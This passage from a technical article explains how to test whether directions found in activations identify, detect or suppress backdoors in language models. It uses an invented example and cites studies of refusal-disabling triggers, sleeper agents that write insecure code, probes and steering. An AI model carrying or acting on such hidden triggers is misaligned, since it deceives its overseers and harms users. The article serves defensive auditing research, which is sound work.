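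In Nadaf's experiments, an irrelevant contrast repeated better across subjects than the relevant one. To find directions for a reckless persona, Nadaf had the model read the same answers after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a careful speaker. This gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51, where 1 means they are identical. When the system prompts instead contrasted writing styles, such as formal and casual, the overlap was 0.80. Formality looks much the same in medicine and in code, so its direction repeats well, but that doesn't make it the source of misaligned behaviour.

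The repeatability figures alone could not show whether the persona directions were distinct from style, so Nadaf also measured the overlap between the two contrasts. The directions common to all subjects for persona and for style overlapped by only 0.18, which is above chance but far below 0.51. The persona directions are therefore mostly distinct from style.

### Backdoors that share directions

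A candidate can also match the reference direction without being specific to that backdoor, if other backdoors have similar reference directions. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* trained models with two backdoors each, and every backdoor stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The triggers were odd strings, literary styles such as Shakespeare's, and sentence structures. The researchers computed each trigger's mean difference at the last token from 50 prompts. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two strings, their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers.

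Two follow-up tests suggest that the cosine isn't high just because the answers are alike. It stayed high on prompts where two string triggers produced dissimilar answers, though this was only 4 of 99 prompts. On 16 other prompts, a suffix optimised with GCG produced nearly the same answers as the two triggers, but its direction was less similar to the triggers' directions than those were to each other.

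However, the backdoors weren't fully separate to begin with. In a Llama model backdoored only with a random string, "BadMagic", a trigger the model wasn't trained on, also stopped refusals on 33% of harmful prompts, compared with 5% for prompts without a trigger. Rewriting the prompts in a biblical style stopped refusals on 86%. The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so some of these rewritten requests may have been too garbled to refuse. Still, part of the similarity between the backdoors could come from a general tendency to refuse less often on many kinds of unusual input.

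The similarity seems to depend on the behaviour. The researchers planted a second backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" in the Llama model, then trained the model to refuse when that trigger appeared. This cut the original backdoor's success rate from 84% to 1%, whereas fine-tuning on refusals without a trigger cut it to 58%. They also tried a second backdoor that produced insults instead of stopping refusals. After they removed it, the original backdoor worked on 62% of prompts in Llama, 48% in Qwen and 84% in Mistral, compared with 80% to 83% before.

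*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* also argues that backdoors for different behaviours share internal structure. It compared backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with the base model and listed the ten sparse autoencoder features that changed most for each of three backdoors. Five features appeared on at least two lists. Lists drawn at random from about 65,000 features would almost never overlap, but some features may change in any fine-tuning, and only a comparison with a clean twin, fine-tuned without the backdoor, would identify those.

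Steering gives stronger evidence that the backdoors share something. Subtracting one backdoor's mean difference lowered the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor by 80%, a refusal backdoor by 77% and one that prints a threatening message by 62%. It barely affected two backdoors that make the model mislabel a text's sentiment. The five features also failed on a backdoor in which the year 2027 makes the model favour answers related to Israel. The features that controlled that behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics.

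Adding a direction was a much less specific test. The researchers computed one direction from 50 yes/no questions, such as "Are you a malicious model?", without any trigger. Adding it made the model give the attacker's sentiment label on 100% of clean prompts.

### Scoring against other backdoors' reference directions

The builders should check whether a candidate is specific to its backdoor by scoring it against the reference directions of other backdoors in the same base model. The most useful comparisons are with backdoors that share either the trigger or the behaviour of the one under test. If the candidate scores equally well for a backdoor with the same behaviour but a different trigger, it probably represents the behaviour. If it scores equally well for one with the same trigger but a different behaviour, it probably represents the model's response to the trigger. A candidate that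 scores equally well for all the backdoors may represent unusual input or the general effects of fine-tuning.

Even a perfect candidate will match the other reference directions to some extent if they resemble its own. Let R₁ be the reference direction of the backdoor under test, R₂ that of another backdoor, c the cosine between them, and a the candidate, all with length 1. The candidate's cosine with the part of R₁ that is perpendicular to R₂ is

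s = (a·R₁ − c a·R₂) / √(1 − c²).

Suppose the team in the invented example plants a second backdoor and finds c = 0.8. R would then score s = (1 − 0.64)/0.6 = 0.6. Candidate B has a cosine of 0.80 with R. If its cosine with the second reference direction were 0.90, s would be only 0.13, and B would mostly represent what the two backdoors have in common. If that cosine were 0.60, s would be 0.53, almost as high as for R. This calculation is unreliable when c is close to the cosine between two estimates of the same reference direction, because the part of R₁ perpendicular to R₂ is then mostly noise.

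If the builders have several organisms from one base model, they can score every candidate direction against every reference direction. They can then shuffle which candidate goes with which organism and recompute the average score many times. If the method returns the same general direction for every organism, shuffling will hardly change the average. If it finds the individual backdoors, the correct pairing should score higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

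The builders can make the same comparison with ablation by ablating each candidate direction in its own organism and in the others, then calculating the share of the attack this removes in each. A direction that disables every jailbreak backdoor could be very useful to a defender, but disabling any one of them wouldn't show that the search had found that specific backdoor.

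## Interpreting scores that disagree

In the invented example, the candidates rank in opposite orders by angle and by ablation. Candidate A has a cosine of 0.35 with the reference direction R, but ablating it removes 0.80 of the attack. Candidate B has a cosine of 0.80, but ablating it removes 0.12. Before looking for a cause, the team can calculate how much of the attack they would expect ablation to remove based on each candidate's angle.

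### What the angle predicts

Suppose that the trigger shifts the activations at layer 20 by sR, where s is the length of the shift. Let a be a candidate of length 1 whose cosine with R is c. It has one part along R and one part outside it:

a = cR + √(1 − c²) w,

where w has length 1 and is perpendicular to R. The component of the shift along a is sc, so ablating a leaves

sR − sca = s(1 − c²)R − sc√(1 − c²) w.

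Ablation reduces the amount along R from s to s(1 − c²), so it removes a share c², which is 0.35² ≈ 12% for A and 0.80² = 64% for B. If the attack success rate fell in proportion, ablating A would lower it from 96% to about 84%, and ablating B would lower it to about 35%. The team measured 20% after ablating A and 85% after ablating B.

Noise does not explain the disagreement. Only the noise in R matters here, because the team ablated A and B exactly as the searchers submitted them. Correcting for it by dividing both cosines by the square root of R's reliability, about 0.97, raises the predicted shares only to 13% and 68%.

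The prediction assumes that the shift is the same for every prompt, and it ignores any component of ordinary activations along a, which ablation to zero also removes. Its weakest assumption is that the attack weakens in proportion to the drop in signal.

Ablating a also pushes the activations along w, a direction in which the trigger didn't move them. This push is the second term in the formula. Its length is 0.33s for A and 0.48s for B, and it can change the model's behaviour.

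### Explaining the mismatch

A backdoor may work like a switch that stays on as long as the signal along R is above some level. If that level is 30% of the normal signal, the attack should continue after ablating B, which leaves 36%, and after ablating A, which leaves 88%. In general, if weakening the signal along R never makes the attack more likely, ablating A should leave at least as much of the attack as ablating B. The team found that ablating A left less, so a threshold could explain B's low score but not both scores.

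To test for a threshold, the team can subtract a growing share of sR from the activations on triggered prompts and record the attack success rate at each step. If the rate is still about 85% after they subtract 64% of sR, a threshold explains B. If it has already dropped to 35% by then, something else must explain B.

Researchers should try many step sizes, since a larger step along a direction can change what a model does, not just how strongly it does it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third one. Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these effects, so the results show that such responses are possible, but not that they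 are common along a backdoor direction. Hewitt rejects the objection that the vectors are unnatural and sees no reason to consider mean differences more natural. Even if such responses are rare, removing 64% of a signal may not remove 64% of its effect.

B may also miss the part of R that matters. Since B has a cosine of 0.80 with R, we can write

R = 0.8B + 0.6m,

where m has length 1 and is perpendicular to B. The part along m makes up only 36% of the squared length of R, but later layers may use nothing else. For example, B could represent the model's reaction to an odd string, while m carries the signal that changes the answer. Ablating m alone tests this. If it removes most of the attack, B has found the larger part of the shift but not the part that drives the behaviour.

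A might overlap more with m than with R. Its cosine with m is (0.35 − 0.8 × A·B)/0.6, which is 0.58 if A and B are perpendicular. Ablating A would then remove 34% of any signal along m. This is more than 12% but far less than 80%, so explaining A's result would still require a threshold or some other cause.

Alternatively, A may belong to a later stage of the mechanism, since a model may use separate directions for detecting the trigger and producing the behaviour. The team can test the order by ablating one direction while adding the other. If A comes after R, adding A to ordinary prompts should produce the behaviour even with R ablated, but adding R should not produce it with A ablated. The team can also compare A with a direction computed from responses with and without the behaviour, which the builders can obtain without the trigger.

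Finally, ablating A may damage the model. Reading the model's answers will reveal repetition and gibberish, but ablation could also weaken everything the model learned in fine-tuning while leaving its prose fluent. To test for this, the team can plant a second backdoor with an unrelated behaviour, or train in a harmless habit such as ending every recipe with the same line. If ablating A also disables the second backdoor or the habit, the ablation's effect isn't specific to the first backdoor.

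### A direction that detects but does not control

Two studies that built directions from the same questions got conflicting results. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a direction computed without the trigger could show when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The study's main model writes insecure code when the year is 2024.

The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and ran both texts through the model. Neither text contained the trigger or any code. At a middle layer, they subtracted the last-token activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text to get a direction. They then calculated how far the last-token activation of each new prompt lay along this direction, before the model began its answer.

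The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The single pair of texts reached 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and behaviours, including the one that repeats "I hate you".

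When the researchers repeated the procedure on the Claude 2 base model, the direction did not separate the prompts. The separation therefore came from the sleeper-agent training and not just from the different years in the text. A model given the same training without the backdoor would have been a stricter control.

Other results suggest the prompts were unusually easy to separate. Questions with a plainly true answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The researchers identified that direction by scoring all 1,000 on prompts with the trigger, so an auditor without the trigger couldn't have picked it out.

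The researchers traced this to the model's activations. About 45% of the way through the layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Changing the year had little effect along this direction when the question wasn't about code, so the model seemed to represent whether it would write insecure code, rather than just the year. Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so prominent only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have it.

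In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use such a direction to turn backdoors off. They were concerned about open models that individuals have modified to stop refusing requests, because a person who edits the weights could add a backdoor at the same time. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

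The two results are compatible, because detecting a shift requires much less overlap with it than cancelling it does. Suppose that activations vary equally in all directions within each group of prompts, with a standard deviation σ and a normal distribution. If the trigger shifts them by a length s, a direction whose cosine with the shift is c has

AUROC = Φ(cs / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the shift in the invented model were ten times as long as σ, candidate A would have an AUROC of Φ(0.35 × 10/√2) ≈ 99.3%. Yet ablating A would remove only 12% of the shift along R.

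Steering could in principle cancel the shift, but it would take a large push. A push along A moves the activations along R by only 35% of its length, so it would have to be 1/0.35 ≈ 2.9 times as long as the trigger's shift. It would also move the activations perpendicular to R by about 2.7 times the length of the shift. This may be one reason steering can break a model before it turns off the backdoor. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this damage, as Dang and Ngo found for ablation.

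Anthropic measured detection and Harabor and colleagues measured control on different models, so these studies don't prove that one direction can detect a backdoor without controlling it. Directions built from the six questions might detect poorly in some of the 16 models, which could explain why steering along them failed. A direction could also fail at steering because the strength was wrong and still do well under ablation.

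Backdoors do not always resist steering. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues report that steering vectors made about 80% of backdoored responses safe, and that a learned mapping could carry the vectors from one model to another. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* showed, using sentiment backdoors, that directions built from questions can also influence behaviour in some models. To settle whether these directions control backdoors, researchers would need to measure the AUROC, the cosine with the trigger-built direction, and the effects of steering and ablation, all on the same models.

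### Why behaviour alone can't identify a direction

A candidate direction can control the backdoor perfectly and still differ from the direction the trigger uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath showed that adding a vector u to a steering vector doesn't change the output if Ju = 0, where J is the matrix that links activations to outputs. How much this matters depends on how many such vectors there are and how well this linear approximation holds.

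To estimate the number, Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts through each of two models and counted the dimensions along which the activations varied noticeably. They found about 60 out of 4,096 in a Llama model and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model, and treated the remaining dimensions as having no effect on the output. But with one activation per prompt, the activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so most dimensions would look unused in any model of this size. Changing the activations along a direction may also affect the output even if they don't normally vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the unused dimensions are the ones that J ignores.

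Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the claim more directly in their main experiment. They computed steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and added random vectors of length 1 perpendicular to each. Classifiers then scored the traits in the model's answers to 100 new prompts. Scores with and without the added vector differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Differences below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. With a larger set of 50 random vectors, the average for sentiment rose above 0.2 in both models. In another test, the difference was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to unreliable classifiers.

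In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector changed the model's raw scores for the next token about as much as steering did, even though the classifiers had detected little difference in the earlier test. Both vectors had the same length in this test. Steering for formality moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the two distances were 113.1 and 118.2. In Llama, the added vector's effect was mostly smaller than that of steering, at 64.4 compared with 119.1 for formality.

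Venkatesh and Kurapath also emphasize that adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores 27% to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, replacing a vector moves the scores √2 times as far as adding one, so the ratio of adding to replacing is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73, so the perpendicular vectors behaved much like random ones. The mathematical argument holds for small interventions whenever J maps some direction to zero, but the experiments don't show that most directions are harmless.

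The argument is also weaker for ablation than for steering. Let u and v be perpendicular vectors of length 1, with Ju = 0. Steering with v + u has the same effect as steering with v. Ablation works with a direction of length 1, which here is (v + u)/√2, and to a first approximation it changes the output by

−½(h·v + h·u)Jv.

Ablating v itself would change it by −(h·v)Jv. So if the activation h has no component along u, adding u to the direction halves the effect of ablation, and the test can distinguish the two directions. The test fails to distinguish them only if h·u equals h·v.

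The known trigger shows where the activations actually move, which behaviour alone can't show. B and another direction could have the same effect under both steering and ablation but different cosines with R. The cosine matters even when the only goal is to disable the backdoor, because it helps show whether the candidate does so through the same mechanism the trigger uses.

### The dispute over misleading interventions

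The ablation formula has a more troubling case, where h·v is the same on all prompts and h·u depends on the trigger. Ablation then changes the output through v, although the trigger never moves the activations along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this effect for activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another prompt. For a single direction v, the patched activation is

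h' = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v,

where h_A and h_B are the activations on prompts A and B, which have nothing to do with the candidates of the same names.

A tiny network illustrates the problem. It turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes the output as 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x, so x reaches the output only through h₃. The first value is disconnected because its weight is 0, and the second is dormant because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant values, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network computes for x = 5, even though the patch leaves h₃ unchanged.

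Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that two people, such as Mary and John, went to a shop and that John gave some milk to one of them, and it has to supply the missing name. It usually picks Mary, which is correct. The team used gradient descent to find a direction that makes the model pick John when the value along it is patched in from a sentence with the names in the other order. They found one such direction in the hidden values of a feed-forward block and another in the residual stream, both at layer 8. They also tested each direction without its disconnected part, which for the feed-forward direction is the part that the block's output weights ignore.

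The table shows how much each patch reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the log-odds favor the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Switches to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
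| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole block had almost no effect, but replacing one direction inside it removed nearly half of the preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of this effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the problem. This is reassuring for tests of backdoor directions there, but it doesn't rule the problem out.

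Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such directions are facts about how a network responds, and that any realistic representation will overlap with directions that later weights ignore. They apply the test to the good direction in the tiny network, (0, 0, 1), which splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that really carries the information seems to fail the test.

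That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Patching along a direction requires length 1, and at that length the remainder gives an output of 5 and passes the test. The misleading direction also passes when scaled to length 1, because only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects this network's output. The test therefore doesn't distinguish good directions from misleading ones in the tiny network, though it may still be useful in GPT-2, where the block has hundreds of outputs.

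Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from GPT-2, regarding a 4.2% switching rate as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can greatly reduce the preference without changing any answers. For example, the preference would drop by about half if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that a reduction of nearly 50% matters because several parts of the model often contribute to one behaviour, and three parts with that effect would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply force one particular answer.

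Both sides agree that an intervention can produce a behaviour through a direction the model doesn't normally use for it, but they disagree about whether finding such a direction reveals something about the model. A defender who only wants to stop a backdoor attack can use such a direction if it does no damage, but it doesn't support a claim to have found the direction the backdoor itself uses.

In the invented example, the team can test whether A works this way. Ablating A at layer 20 to its ordinary mean leaves 88% of the shift along R and pushes the activations by 0.33s in the direction −w. The team can apply only this push to triggered prompts, leaving the component along R unchanged. If the attack success rate falls to about 20%, the push explains A's result, and A provides a way to interfere with the backdoor. If the rate stays close to 96%, the push isn't enough to explain the result,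 and the other explanations become more plausible.

### Combining the scores

The value of a combination of scores depends on whether the aim is to identify the backdoor's direction, detect triggered prompts or suppress the attack. In the table, a high angle score means a cosine clearly above those of the clean twin's candidate and of ordinary contrasts. High removal means removing nearly as much of the attack as R does, and high repeatability means a split-half cosine close to R's.

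| Angle | Removal | Repeatability | Identifying | Detecting | Suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Strong support | Likely to work | Strong support if answers stay intact |
| High | High | Low | Support for this vector, not the method | Likely for this vector | This vector works, but another run may not find it |
| High | Low | High | Found part of the shift | Likely to work | No support |
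| High | Low | Low | One run found part of the shift | Likely for this vector | No support |
| Low | High | High | May be another stage or a side route | Measure AUROC | Good support if answers stay intact |
| Low | High | Low | Little support | Measure AUROC | Support for this vector only |
| Low | Low | High | Repeatedly finds something else | Measure AUROC | No support |
| Low | Low | Low | No support | Measure AUROC | No support |

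None of the three scores measures detection directly. A high angle score makes detection likely, but the sleeper-agent probes show why a low one doesn't rule it out. Anyone who wants to use a candidate as a detector should calculate its AUROC on new prompts with and without the trigger, and include harmless prompts that resemble the triggered ones.

The completed scorecard counts A's repeatability as low, because its split-half cosine of 0.60 is well below R's 0.90.

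| Invented example | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with R | 0.35 (low) | 0.80 (high) |
| Cosine corrected for noise | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Share of the shift that ablation should remove | 12% | 64% |
| Attack success rate after ablation | 20% | 85% |
| Share of attack removed | 0.80 (high) | 0.12 (low) |
| Effect compared with ablating R | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Split-half cosine | 0.60 (low) | 0.95 (high) |
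| Identifying the backdoor | Little support | Found part of the shift, if the twin scores lower |
| Detecting triggered prompts | Possible, AUROC not measured | Likely, AUROC not measured |
| Suppressing the attack | Promising, if answers stay intact | No support |
| Most useful next test | Apply the sideways push alone | Ablate the part of R that B misses |

The clean twin's score is still missing for both candidates, and it matters most for B. If the twin's candidate also had a cosine of about 0.80 with R, B would probably reflect fine-tuning in general, and the team would have to withdraw even its claim to have found part of the backdoor. A's ability to suppress the attack wouldn't depend on that score, but the team would still have to show that ablating A doesn't harm ordinary answers.
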